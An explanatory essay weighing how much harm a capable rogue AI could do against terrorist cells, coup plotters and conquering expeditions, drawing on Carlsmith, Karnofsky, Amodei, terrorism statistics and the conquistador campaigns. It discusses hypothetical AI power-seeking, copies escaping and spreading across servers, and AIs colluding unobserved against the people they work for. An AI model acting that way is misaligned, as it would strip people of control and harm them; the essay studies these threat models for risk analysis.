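# How much harm could one capable AI do, compared with a small group of people?

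## What exactly is being compared?

Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often explain how dangerous an AI system could be by comparing it to dangerous people. If an AI somewhat better than the best human experts turned against humanity, we might expect it to do as much damage as a few very able criminals, or as much as a hostile nation. Much of the gap between these estimates comes from what people mean by harm and what they count as one AI, not from how clever the AI is.

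A *moderately superhuman AI* is somewhat better than the best people at most intellectual work, but not so far ahead that we can't estimate its abilities. A *superintelligence* is far better than the best people in virtually every field, and comparing it with criminals or nations doesn't tell us much. An AI is *misaligned* if it pursues aims that its makers and users did not intend and would not accept. A *rogue AI* is a misaligned AI that is acting against people, whether or not it has escaped from their computers. A *small group* is anything from a handful to a few thousand people who act together without the backing of a state.

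A capable AI seeking power is better compared with people than with an industrial accident, because it would work against those trying to stop it, as a human enemy would. Nuclear contamination, by contrast, is hard to clean up but does not try to spread, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) points out in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*

### Three measures of severity

Harm can mean deaths and damage, the chance of a *takeover* (a seizure of control that the rest of humanity cannot reverse), or how bad the world would be afterwards. Carlsmith separates these in his six-premise argument. One premise is that misaligned systems will seek power in ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of damage. The next is that this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. The last is that this would be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction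 of humanity's long-term potential. Each premise is conditional on the ones before it, so a reader can accept the premise about damage and still reject the two that follow.

An actor can rank high on one measure and low on another. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, Kaj Sotala (2018) coined the term *major strategic advantage* for a position strong enough to threaten a global catastrophe, which he defines as ten million or more deaths. An AI in that position might strike too early, kill hundreds of millions of people and lose. Causing such harm doesn't require extraordinary intelligence because, as Sotala notes, a person of ordinary intelligence with authority over a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war.

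An AI could also gain control without a massacre. In another of Sotala's scenarios, control passes to an AI adviser that Google comes to rely on for its business strategy. Google follows the adviser into increasingly questionable territory and becomes too powerful for society to stop.

Deaths and damage also depend on the defenders. The *offence-defence balance* compares the resources needed to attack with the resources needed to protect against the attack. Sotala gives the example of biological warfare, where the skill an attacker needs to be a major threat depends on how good the world's biological defences are. An AI could therefore become more or less dangerous as defences change, even if its abilities stayed the same.

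In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky expects that victorious AIs would by default run the world according to whatever goals they happened to have. They might give no weight to beauty or to preventing suffering. A human dictator could win just as irreversibly and leave a quite different world, so knowing who would win does not settle how bad the result would be. Karnofsky counts humanity as defeated only if the AIs can kill, enslave or forcibly contain everybody, a demanding test that Sotala's Google would not meet.

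### Four human yardsticks

The comparison with a terrorist cell is about destruction: how many people a few attackers can kill, and how much they can wreck, with no army and usually no prospect of governing anything. Even a cell that causes great destruction may make almost no progress toward a takeover.

A coup plot is an attempt to seize a state from inside. *AI-enabled coups*, a report on how a small group or even one person might use advanced AI to take power, identifies heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects as the most likely plotters, all of whom already hold positions of authority. The report starts from the premise that today even dictators depend on others, because they need soldiers to use force and civil servants to govern. The coup comparison therefore measures how much cooperation a would-be ruler needs, and how much of it machines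 could replace. It does not transfer neatly to a rogue AI, which would be the plotter itself rather than a tool of human plotters, and might start without any position of authority.

The comparison with a conquering expedition comes from Daniel Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, which describes three sixteenth-century campaigns in which forces of between a couple of hundred and about a thousand Europeans defeated far larger powers. Kokotajlo, who warns that he is no historian, claims that a force with a tiny share of the world's resources and a modest advantage in technology and cunning can occasionally conquer large parts of the world.

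Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, compares AI to a country of experts in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He asks readers how they would advise a major state if 50 million people, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and thinking ten times as fast as we do, appeared somewhere in the world around 2027. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) summed up the comparison as "AI with nation-state power". The comparison is of total capacity, which is ability multiplied by numbers and by speed. Amodei thinks such a country would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to. He treats the danger of a rogue AI separately from two dangers that come from people using AI: terrorists who borrow the country's talent, and a dictator or company that owns it.

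The four yardsticks differ far more in how many members they assume than in how brilliant those members are. An AI "like a terrorist cell" and an AI "like a country of geniuses" could be the same model, run once or millions of times. None of the four was designed to measure how bad the world would be afterwards.

### What counts as one AI

"One AI" is the loosest term in the comparison. It can mean one running copy of a model, called an instance. It can also mean all the copies of that model, and a company can run as many as its hardware allows. Or it can mean a model together with its successors. This last meaning matters because AI systems increasingly help to build the next ones, and Amodei thinks they may be only one to two years from doing so autonomously.

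A single copy of a capable AI on a rented server is one very able worker. Amodei estimates that it works perhaps ten to a hundred times faster than a person, except when it has to wait for the physical world or for other software. But somebody has to pay the rent, and the server's owner can switch it off. A gang of talented criminals seems roughly the right comparison, though it may overstate what the copy could do.

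Now suppose that every copy of a widely used model turned to the same hostile purpose. The copies already work inside companies and public offices, with the passwords and permissions their work requires, and switching them all off would stop that work. Karnofsky argues that such a population could threaten civilisation even if each member were no cleverer than a person, because it could rival humanity in numbers and resources. Here the hostile nation is the closer comparison, although the model is the same in both cases.

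The small case can also grow into the large one. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, notes that an AI on one computer could copy itself onto as many others as it can access, then pool what all the copies have learned. The copy on the rented server remains comparable to a lone criminal only while something, such as a shortage of money or hardware, prevents this.

*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?* describes a scenario exercise in Washington in which an AI openly went rogue and the players had every server in the world unplugged. The shutdown took a few months, by which time a very capable AI had escaped, and the players lost. I would not rely heavily on this as evidence, partly because an exercise reflects the assumptions of the people who run it, and the AI in this one seems to have been well beyond moderately superhuman. But it does show why the number of copies people switch off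 may matter less than whether they switch off all of them.

In a later essay, Carlsmith offers a rule for counting agents, though he says he has not pinned it down in detail. He treats a set of running copies as a single agent if they share a lineage and have the same impartial goals, meaning that they are working towards the same consequences in the world, described without reference to which copy benefits. Copies of one model with the same impartial goals therefore count as one agent, as do updated versions that keep those goals and new systems that the old ones trained to share them. Models from two different companies are separate agents even if their goals are similar, and so are identical copies that each care only about their own survival. Carlsmith compares this to human cloning, where your clones would count as "you" in this sense if you were altruistic but not if you were selfish.

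Under this rule, counting processes isn't enough to count AIs. A million copies could be one agent or a million, depending on their goals, which are among the hardest things to find out about an AI. The rule also changes the meaning of familiar reassurances such as "No single AI could take over the world." That claim is modest if it refers to one copy on one server, but very strong if it refers to a single agent in Carlsmith's sense, which may include as many copies as a country has people.

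### Decisive strategic advantage

The usual term for the power to take over is *decisive strategic advantage*, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). An AI has this advantage when its technological and other advantages are sufficient for "complete world domination" (quoted in Sotala). An actor in this position could overpower everyone else if it tried, but it might not try.

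In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale counts an actor as having the advantage only if it has both the ability and the plausible political will to stop all others from developing stronger technology while it continues developing its own. One of his examples is a pathogen that would kill 99% of humanity and spare a select few. A terrorist group might find that acceptable, so the weapon could be decisive for it, while a democracy would never release it. For comparing a rogue AI with a human group, Bostrom's version, which separates ability from will, seems clearer because the question already assumes that the AI is hostile. But Pimpale's example shows that a weapon's value depends on who owns it.

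The advantage also depends on the opposition. *Decisive strategic advantage*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that a technology powerful enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It adds that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it, because the winner may have to be safe from every existing or future attack.

Even in a real case, it can be unclear who holds the advantage. In a reading group on Bostrom's book, one participant suggested that the United States could have dominated the world with its first atomic bombs. Another doubted it, because the Soviet Union had already survived such heavy losses to Germany. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, thought the country could plausibly have done it, but that any small group within it would have struggled to do the same.

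Carlsmith splits the concept into four kinds, according to how many AI agents are involved and whether they have to cooperate.

| Kind | Definition | What must happen for disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | Some AI agent could take over without the cooperation of any other AI agent | That one agent tries |
| Coordination | Some set of AI agents could take over by coordinating, and they are able to coordinate | All of them try, and they coordinate |
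| Short-term correlation | If some set of AI agents all sought power in harmful ways within a relatively short period, nearly all humans would lose power, even without coordination among the AIs | All of them choose to seek power within that short period |
| Long-term correlation | As for short-term correlation, but over a relatively long period | All of them choose to seek power at some point in that long period |

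Carlsmith says that "could take over" is a simplification. Any attempt succeeds with some probability, so there may be no single day on which an AI acquires the advantage, and successive systems may just have better and better odds. The unilateral kind of advantage rules out help from other AI agents but not from people, so an AI that won through human allies would still count.

Carlsmith thinks people should aim never to let any AI agent have a unilateral advantage, by keeping the rest of the world strong enough relative to each one. A coordination advantage is harder to avoid, because the obvious way to restrain a powerful AI is with other powerful AIs, which might defend computers against its hacking or check work that humans can no longer follow. Together, all these AIs may be strong enough to take over. They would still need an opportunity for *collusion*, that is, for cooperating against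 the interests of the people they work for, and they may not get one if they can't communicate unobserved.

Cutting off communication between AIs doesn't prevent a *correlated failure*, in which many AI systems go wrong at about the same time from a shared cause, without any agreement between them. A war, a natural disaster, or the sight of another AI trying to seize power might make a grab for power look worthwhile to many AIs at once. Carlsmith imagines an AI that escapes from its developer and spreads across server farms in one country, and a second AI that does the same in another country without knowing about the first. If the second escape comes six months after the first, people may have regained full control by then, but if it comes within a few days, they have to deal with both at once.

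A long-term correlation advantage is easier to prevent than a short-term one because there is more time for correction. But where it exists, it is more worrying, because humanity loses even if the AIs act months apart. Carlsmith admits that the term "strategic advantage" is a stretch for either kind, since AIs that do not coordinate may have no common strategy.

The same scheme also applies to people. Carlsmith observes that no human today could take over the world without the cooperation of other humans. But some groups of people already have something like a coordination or correlation advantage, at least over individual countries. If all of an army's officers agreed, for example, they could overthrow many governments. Most of us are fairly calm about this. Carlsmith asks how much of that calm comes from trusting those people's motives, how much comes from other things, and whether those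 other things would still be there if the officers were AIs.

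## How much harm have small groups of people done?

Researchers have counted terrorist attacks and coups for decades. Their counts are the best record we have of how many people a small group can kill and how often one can seize a state.

### Deaths in terrorist attacks

Most terrorist attacks kill few people or nobody. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) analyzes a database of more than 28,000 attacks worldwide between 1968 and mid-2006. Of these, 9,101 killed at least one person. Those attacks killed a little over four people each on average, and the deadliest killed 2,749.

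That average is a poor guide to what terrorists can do, because deaths per attack follow a *heavy-tailed distribution*. Small attacks are very common, but enormous ones are much less rare than the average would lead us to expect. Clauset and colleagues describe the deadlier attacks with a formula called a *power law*:

P(x) ∝ x^(−α)

Here x is the number of deaths, P(x) is how often attacks with that many deaths occur, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The exponent α sets how quickly attacks become rarer as they become deadlier. For attacks with at least 12 deaths, the best estimate of α was 2.38, which means that an attack with twice as many deaths is about five times rarer. Attacks that kill at least 1,000 people are far from impossible, but they are about 24 times rarer than attacks that kill at least 100.

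Human height is different, since nobody is ten times as tall as the average person. Clauset and colleagues calculate that if Americans' heights followed a power law with roughly the same average, about 10,000 of them would be as tall as a giraffe and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. In the 1940s, the physicist Lewis Fry Richardson found the same kind of power-law pattern in the death tolls of wars. The pattern in attacks suggests that a huge attack may not need a special explanation, because the processes that produce small attacks may occasionally produce a huge one.

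In the most extreme case, the attacks of September 11, 2001, nineteen hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people. The 9/11 Commission, the official American inquiry, estimated that the plot cost between $400,000 and $500,000. The database counts the attacks in New York, Washington and Pennsylvania as three separate events, so its figure of 2,749 deaths covers New York alone. The next deadliest attack up to 2007 was a set of truck bombings in Sinjar, Iraq, which killed about 500 people.

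An attack as large as the one on New York on September 11 was unlikely but not a fluke, judging by the estimates in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2013). Clauset and Woodard took a record of 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007, removed the New York attack, and fitted curves to the rest. They repeated this on thousands of random resamples of the data to see how much the results varied. Then they calculated the chance of at least one attack that large in those 40 years. The power law gave about 30% or 35%, depending on where they started the curve. Two other heavy-tailed curves, which fitted the data about as well, gave 19% and 11%.

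The estimates range from 11% to 35%, which shows how little we can learn from a handful of very large attacks. Paddock (2013), in *Editorial*, reports that other statisticians questioned how best to model such rare events and whether attacks are independent of each other. One response, *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014), points out that the same estimate sounds ominous over 40 years and harmless as a daily risk of about 1 in 100,000, and that neither is much use for planning. These are fair objections to the exact numbers, but they weaken the broader finding less: the worst attack is hundreds of times deadlier than the average one.

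The chance of a catastrophic attack also rises with the number of attacks, even if the attackers are no more skilled. For the decade from 2012 to 2021, Clauset and Woodard forecast a 4–12% chance of another attack on the scale of September 11 if terrorists carried out about 400 deadly attacks a year. At 2,000 a year the chance was 19–46%, and at 10,000 a year it was 64–94%.

*Common Statistical Patterns in Urban Terrorism* (2019) later found the same pattern in deaths in individual cities, using a different database. *Patterns in Conflict Dynamics in Yemen and Syria* (2026) applied the formula to deaths per event in two civil wars, but it isn't independent evidence for the pattern, because it took the power law from a theory of how groups of fighters merge and break up and did not test it against other curves.

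Sotala's threshold for a global catastrophe is ten million deaths, more than 3,000 times the toll in New York. If we extend Clauset and Woodard's power law that far, the chance of an attack killing that many people is less than one in a billion. At 2,000 deadly attacks a year, that is less than once in 500,000 years. This extrapolation is too long to trust, and a disease that spread from person to person would not follow a curve fitted mostly to bombs and guns. But the calculation suggests that a small group could not get anywhere near ten million deaths by doing more of what terrorists already do, and would need a different kind of weapon.

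### Do bigger groups kill more?

Clauset and Gleditsch (2009), in *The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations*, studied nearly 400 organisations and found no sign that large, experienced ones carried out deadlier attacks than new ones with a few members. Larger organisations killed more people in total because they attacked more often.

Their explanation is that planning and carrying out each attack takes labour, so a cell can manage only so many, and an organisation that wants to attack more often needs more cells. In their simulation, attacks bring publicity, which attracts recruits, who form new cells that work in parallel with the old ones. The time between attacks shrinks, although each cell works no faster. On these assumptions, the delay before the next attack is inversely proportional to the number of attacks so far, so after ten times as many attacks, it is about a tenth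 as long.

All this depends on the claim that nobody can automate terrorist attacks. Clauset and Gleditsch recognised that cyberattacks might be a partial exception. They thought cyberattacks might need substantially less labour, but doubted that anyone could mass-produce them either. They were writing well before AI agents could do such work.

Among organisations that carry out terrorist attacks, having more members has not reliably made each attack more severe. This finding covers only such organisations, so it doesn't show that one person is as dangerous as an army. For our comparison, it suggests that extra numbers alone would let a hostile group carry out more attacks rather than bigger ones.

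### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, an apocalyptic Japanese sect, had money, scientists and a wish to kill on a large scale, but it killed far fewer people than the September 11 hijackers did.

The sect turned to violence after failing to win influence through elections, according to The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror*. It set up its first weapons laboratory in 1990 and began with biological weapons. That year its members sprayed what they believed to be a deadly toxin near the Japanese parliament, the Imperial Palace and American military bases. The toxin was harmless, and nobody noticed the attacks. In 1993 the sect released another biological agent over a neighbourhood. Some pets and birds died and residents complained about the smell, but it injured no one.

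Aum Shinrikyo had more success with chemical weapons. On March 20, 1995, its members released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway. Zanders counts thirteen deaths and more than 5,500 injuries in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. The number of injured is uncertain, and Clauset and colleagues warn that the figure of about 5,000 casualties in their own database is too high. The truck bombs in Sinjar killed many times more people with much simpler technology.

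In *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, Rosenau (2001) thinks Aum's failure shows that biological weapons are much harder to make and use than many people had claimed. Aum had impressive resources, dedicated people and strong motivation, so a lack of money or commitment can't easily explain the failure. The problem seems to have been turning these into a working weapon. The Strategist attributes the failures to crude production methods and to scientists who could not make their material effective.

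It is hard to generalise from one sect. Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, calls Aum's biological programme the most extensive uncovered outside a state, and counts only one other known effort of a similar kind, the anthrax letters posted to American politicians and journalists in 2001. Perhaps Aum was unusually incompetent, and a better-run group with the same money would have killed thousands. Evidence about what went on inside the sect was also thin for years, until Danzig, Sageman and Leighton published *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), a study of its weapons work that drew on long interviews with important members, some of them on death row (NTI, *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*).

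Still, Aum is the best available evidence about a group that had money and wanted mass death, and it suggests that money and intent are not enough. If anything, it also suggests that the group might have succeeded with better scientists, since it seems to have lacked skill. According to Bleek, repeated failure did not deter the sect, which is also discouraging.

### How often coups succeed

Coup plotters achieve their own goals much more often. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, compiled the data that most later studies use. They found 457 attempts, almost exactly half of which (227) succeeded. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* uses an updated version of their data and counts 491 attempts since 1950, about half of them successful.

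These numbers depend on a narrow definition. Powell explains on his website that he and Thyne count only illegal and open attempts by the military or other members of the state's elite to remove the sitting leader. They count an attempt as a success if the plotters or their agents hold power for at least seven days. So the figures cover only insiders, who often command troops already, and a coup counts as a success even if the new government falls after two weeks, which is far from an irreversible takeover.

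A success rate of one half also leaves out plots that never reached an attempt. The *Coup d'État Project* at the University of Illinois's Cline Center lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies from 1945 to early 2026. Of the coups that plotters launched, 54% succeeded. Including the conspiracies lowers the share to 41%. It would fall further if we could count the plots that people discussed and then quietly dropped.

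Plotters are also unlikely to attempt a coup without a good chance of winning, according to *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts*, because failure can mean prison, exile or death for them, and sometimes punishment for their families. The paper counts 491 coups in more than 12,000 "country-years" (one country observed for one year). That is about one coup for every 25 country-years, so in most countries, in most years, no one who could attempt a coup does so.

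A few hundred soldiers can sometimes take over a country whose army has a hundred thousand. In *Seizing Power* (2014), which draws largely on coup attempts in Ghana, the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that the outcome depends mostly on what soldiers expect other soldiers to do. He thinks this matters more than two familiar explanations, which side has more firepower and which side soldiers prefer politically. Few soldiers want to fight their own comrades, and nobody wants to end up on the losing side, so each soldier tries to work out whom the others will follow and follows the same people.

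On this account, the plotters' main job is to make their victory look certain, so they often rush to seize a radio or television station and announce that they are already in control, even when they hold little else. If enough soldiers believe the announcement, the plotters do gain control, but the same plot may collapse with little fighting if a loyal general gets on the air first. Senior officers have an advantage because they can shape expectations through the chain of command, while junior officers usually have to start by taking something by force.

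If Singh is right, coup plotters win by getting a much larger, existing organisation to obey them. Coups are therefore a poor guide to what a small group could do without allies, though they are useful for judging how quickly power can change hands when many people are waiting to see what everyone else will do.

### Can a plot stay secret?

Terrorists and coup plotters both need secrecy, and people often assume that a large conspiracy is bound to leak. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) tried to estimate how likely such a leak is. He wanted to test popular conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings, but his model also applies to real plots.

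Suppose that N people know the secret, and that each has the same small chance p of exposing it in any year, on purpose or by accident. A single leak is enough to end the plot. If the membership stays constant, the probability L that the plot has leaked after t years is roughly

L = 1 − exp(−Npt)

where exp is the exponential function. The product Npt is the number of leaks we would expect over the whole period, so doubling the membership has the same effect as keeping the secret for twice as long. This is a simplified form. Grimes's own formula is L = 1 − exp(−t[1 − (1 − p)^N]), which gives almost the same answer for small groups and a slightly lower one for very large groups.

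To estimate p, Grimes used three scandals: PRISM, the US National Security Agency (NSA) surveillance programme that Edward Snowden exposed; the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated; and the misuse of forensic evidence at the FBI. For each scandal, he took the largest plausible number of people involved and the time before exposure, and assumed that the chance of a leak had reached at least one half by then. PRISM gave the lowest rate, 4.09 in a million per person per year, and the FBI case gave a rate 60 times higher. The table applies both rates to groups of three sizes, using his formula.

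| People who know | Chance of a leak within ten years, lowest rate | Chance of a leak within ten years, highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.08% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 4% | 89% |
| 100,000 | 97% | over 99% |

With the simplified formula, the figure for 100,000 people at the lowest rate is 98% instead of 97%.

A reader posting as nmrqip (2016) soon pointed out an error in the paper, in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*. In some of Grimes's graphs, the chance that a plot had already leaked went down over time, which is impossible because a leaked secret can't become secret again. The error affected only plots whose membership shrinks, for example because members die. Grimes (2016) fixed it in *Correction* and noted that the results for constant membership still stood. He used the corrected model, with the same lowest leak rate, for conspiracy theories about COVID-19 in *Medical disinformation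 and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021).

Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes estimated p from only three cases, all of them conspiracies that people had exposed. Nobody can count the conspiracies that are still secret, so real conspirators may leak less often than the three cases suggest. Hagen also objects to the headcounts. For PRISM, Grimes used the entire staff of the NSA, about 30,000 people, although far fewer would have known about the programme. This error makes the estimate of p too low, because if fewer people shared the secret, each of them must have been more likely to reveal it. Grimes deliberately chose the high number to be generous to the conspirators.

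Hagen also reports an argument by the philosopher M Dentith that the people who exposed these scandals were outsiders who came across the plots and objected, not conspirators. Hagen thinks this goes a little too far, since all three worked in or for the institutions concerned, but he agrees that Grimes was not really measuring how often conspirators talk. Some plots also don't need lasting secrecy. Coup plotters, for example, need it only until they act.

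So I would not put much weight on "4 in a million". The comparison between group sizes is more useful, because it holds for any value of p as long as people leak independently and at similar rates. On this model, leaks threaten large plots far more than small ones. Even at the highest of Grimes's rates, twenty people have a good chance of keeping a secret for ten years, and most terrorist plots need much less time. If leaks from inside were our main protection, small groups would kill thousands of people far more often than they do.

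One weakness in that conclusion is that members of a terrorist cell may be much worse at keeping secrets than people in a government department. They may boast, quarrel, or turn out to be working for the police. If each member had a 1% chance of exposing the plot in a year, a group of twenty planning for two years would have about a 30% chance of being exposed. More than two-thirds of such plots would still escape exposure, so small groups must be limited mainly by something else.

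### What holds small groups back

The clearest limit in Aum's case was skill. Killing very large numbers of people takes several kinds of expertise, and a group of twenty can include only a few experts. It can't hire openly, and it can't ask outside specialists for help without explaining why. Supplies are another limit. Explosives and firearms accounted for 87% of the attacks with casualties in Clauset and colleagues' data, presumably because people can get them and know how to use them. More destructive materials are harder to buy or make, and trying to get them can attract attention.

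A group can try to solve these problems by recruiting, which also gives it more labour. But every recruit is another person who might talk, make a mistake or change their mind, so the group has to choose between staying small enough to trust everyone and growing large enough to do more. This choice is harder for coup plotters, because they need the cooperation of soldiers whom they can't safely ask in advance.

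The work of police and intelligence services is hard to measure because its results are mostly attacks that didn't happen. Clauset and Woodard point out that their data include only attacks that terrorists carried out, so the estimates already reflect whatever governments did to prevent others. We therefore can't treat the historical death toll as what small groups would do if nobody tried to stop them. Clauset and Gleditsch also note that a very deadly attack may lead a state to destroy the group, and may shock the people whose support the group hoped to win.

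This last point is one reason why few groups seem to want mass death. Most terrorists want something from the survivors, such as territory, a change of policy or new followers, and killing as many people as possible is often a bad way to get it. Of the 10,878 attacks with casualties that Clauset and colleagues examined, only 19 involved chemical or biological weapons. Some of that rarity must be due to the difficulty of making the weapons rather than a lack of interest in using them. Nobody knows how much, which makes it harder to estimate the risk from a hostile AI that might have the skill Aum lacked and no need for human sympathisers.

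## Have small groups ever overpowered much larger societies?

Conquering expeditions are closer to what people fear from a rogue AI than terrorism or coups are, because a few outsiders arrived and their side ended up ruling millions. Terrorists rarely hope to govern anyone, and coup plotters start inside the state they want to seize. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (Kokotajlo, February 2020) uses three such expeditions to argue that an AI could take over the world without overwhelming power.

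He was answering a view he had heard from several people, including Katja Grace and the AI researcher Paul Christiano. As he summarises it, nobody can take over the world without more power than the rest of the world combined. A would-be conqueror must therefore start out very strong, like China or the United States, or grow much faster than everyone else for a while. If this is right, a moderately superhuman AI running on one company's computers is far too weak.

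Kokotajlo thinks the conquistadors needed only a modest advantage to overpower much larger societies, although they knew little about the places they attacked and kept fighting one another. Part of that advantage was better weapons, but he suspects that another part was skill in strategy and diplomacy, which came from experience rather than talent. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have taken over Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment and trained them to use it, even though they would have known the country far better than Cortés did.

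### The three campaigns

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, according to Kokotajlo, who took these figures from Wikipedia. Kokotajlo puts the population of the Aztec empire at several million and that of its capital, Tenochtitlan, at more than 200,000. Cortés gained allies among peoples who resented Aztec rule, entered the capital as a guest and took the emperor hostage. His expedition was illegal, and the Spanish governor sent a force twice as large to arrest him. Cortés defeated it and added the survivors to his army. In 1520 the people of the capital rose against the Spaniards, who fought their way out with heavy losses. Cortés returned the next year with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 Indigenous warriors, and took the city.

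Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 men and 67 horses (Subrahmanyam and Parker 2008, *Arms and the Asian*). The empire was larger than the Aztec one, but it was in the middle of an epidemic and a civil war. The emperor, Atahualpa, had just defeated his brother when he agreed to meet the Spaniards, who ambushed his retinue and captured him. Pizarro gave orders through him for months, then had him killed and took the capital, Cuzco, in alliance with some of the Inca generals. The Spaniards ruled through a puppet, Manco Inca, until he rebelled. Manco wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake Cuzco. By Kokotajlo's account, Spanish control was not complete until 1572.

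In 1506 the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque helped his king plan to capture the ports that controlled trade across the Indian Ocean, rather than conquer an empire. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and in several battles his enemies had more cannons and gunpowder. He still took a series of ports, including Malacca, a city-state in Southeast Asia. Kokotajlo considers the plan complete by 1513.

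### Disease

Many readers objected that smallpox defeated the Aztecs and Incas, and that the Spaniards merely arrived at the right time. Europeans had brought the disease to the Americas, where nobody had immunity to it.

Kokotajlo replied that smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had taken their emperor hostage and fled the capital, and that it killed his allies as well as his enemies. It played no part in Afonso's victories. Kokotajlo also argued that even if disease made the Aztecs and Incas 90% weaker, their defeat would still show that a small force could overcome a society 1,000 times its size, instead of 10,000 times. His critics answered that a society that has lost most of its people is weaker than its remaining numbers suggest, because it may also have lost its commanders, harvests and ability to organise a defence.

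For a while, Kokotajlo accepted that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos, but he withdrew the concession after reading three long history books. Before starting the first book, he had recorded his expectations in *predictions questions about conquistadors* so that he couldn't adjust them afterwards. When he finished, he judged that Cortés would have had more than a 10% chance of winning without the disease, and possibly more than 50%.

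That is a guess, and it fits Mexico better than Peru. The same book attributes the Inca civil war to the epidemic, so disease may have created the division that Pizarro exploited. The book is also a poor authority on the question. It dates from the nineteenth century and is evidently by William Prescott, and historians have been trying for decades to move away from his way of telling the story.

### Who defeated the empires?

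These historians pose the most serious challenge to Kokotajlo's first telling. Dyck (2024) reviews eight recent books on the conquests in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*. He argues that scholars spent most of five centuries asking how a small group of Spaniards defeated the armies of huge empires, and that this question is misleading. The conquistadors' own accounts encouraged it because they left out or played down most of the people who did the fighting.

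Kokotajlo's figures support the objection. The army that took Tenochtitlan in the final assault was large, with between 80 and 200 Indigenous warriors for every Spaniard. He estimates the Aztec army at 80,000 to 300,000, so the two sides may have been about equal in size.

The other members of that army had their own reasons for fighting alongside Cortés. Stefan Rinke, in one of the books that Dyck reviews, describes the fall of the city as the culmination of a larger war among the peoples of the region. The Tlaxcalans and the Totonacs joined the Spaniards because they saw the alliance as useful for their own political aims. Matthew Restall, another of the historians, now doubts his own phrase "native allies" because local leaders often arranged the alliances. In Guatemala, according to Lovell, Lutz and Kramer, the conquest was at least as much an Indigenous undertaking as a Spanish one.

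These historians don't treat disease as the main explanation, either. R. Alan Covey, who writes about Peru, plays down both disease and technology. He gives examples of Incas capturing horses and forcing Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder, which suggests that an advantage in equipment could shrink quickly once the other side had seen it.

Kokotajlo accepts much of this. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a short talk given a few months after his post, he described military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". A conqueror can defeat opponents a few at a time. Each victory brings new allies who help win the next battle, and some rivals change sides without a fight. People back whoever they expect others to back, much as soldiers do during a coup in Singh's account. When a listener asked how conquered people could strengthen an army so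 quickly, Kokotajlo replied that native allies had made up 98% of Cortés's army.

Kokotajlo and the historians therefore agree more than they seem to about how Tenochtitlan fell, but they differ over how much the Spaniards had won. Spanish rulers left many local elites in charge for years and kept collecting tribute through existing systems. *Historically Speaking, Did the West Really Win?* (RealClearHistory, 2019), a review of J. C. Sharman's book *Empires of the Weak*, points out that even in the Americas, real control took decades.

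Kokotajlo argues that the date when resistance stopped being realistic matters more than the date of full control. Once people can no longer throw the invaders out, they have lost, even if the worst consequences take another century to arrive. This is a sensible way to think about a takeover, since by definition the losers can't reverse it. But that point is hard to date in Peru. Although Manco Inca's rebellion failed, it did enough damage to suggest that the outcome was still undecided several years after Atahualpa's capture.

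### Ships, ports and support from home

Kokotajlo points out that Spain and Portugal sent the three commanders reinforcements but never committed anything close to their full strength, so he treats the campaigns as conquests of states by non-state groups. This description best fits Cortés, who was disobeying orders, and least fits Afonso, who was carrying out a royal plan and received more help.

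Even Cortés benefited from having a kingdom behind him. The soldiers who came to arrest him helped to replace his losses. Kokotajlo also concedes that rulers may have received Cortés and Pizarro only because they claimed to represent a powerful state. A rogue AI would have no state behind it, though Kokotajlo suggests that it could make a similar claim by telling people that every future AI would want the same things.

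Afonso's case matters a great deal to the argument because it is the only one of the three without an epidemic. But he took ports, and the great land empires of Asia survived. Subrahmanyam and Parker write that 168 men with 67 horses could not have destroyed the Mughal Empire, which ruled much of India from the 1520s. The Portuguese in India often remarked that Asia was not like America, because their Asian opponents had firearms and steel swords. Subrahmanyam and Parker conclude that a slight military advantage was decisive only against societies that had been cut off from the rest of the world's technology.

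Other scholars doubt that Europeans had even a slight general advantage. The article *Myths of military revolution* attributes European expansion before the Industrial Revolution to the Europeans' success in finding local allies and, above all, to their deference to powerful non-European states. Sharman makes a similar case in his book *Empires of the Weak*. According to a review in the New York Journal of Books, he thinks most Europeans realised they had little chance of mastering the Asian empires, which could field far larger armies. Many of the Europeans' coastal bases existed only because a local ruler allowed them.

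Kokotajlo asks why it should matter whether Afonso conquered ports or civilisations, since he was heavily outnumbered either way. Malacca alone had far more people and soldiers than he did. His main advantages were at sea, so we would expect him to win ports.

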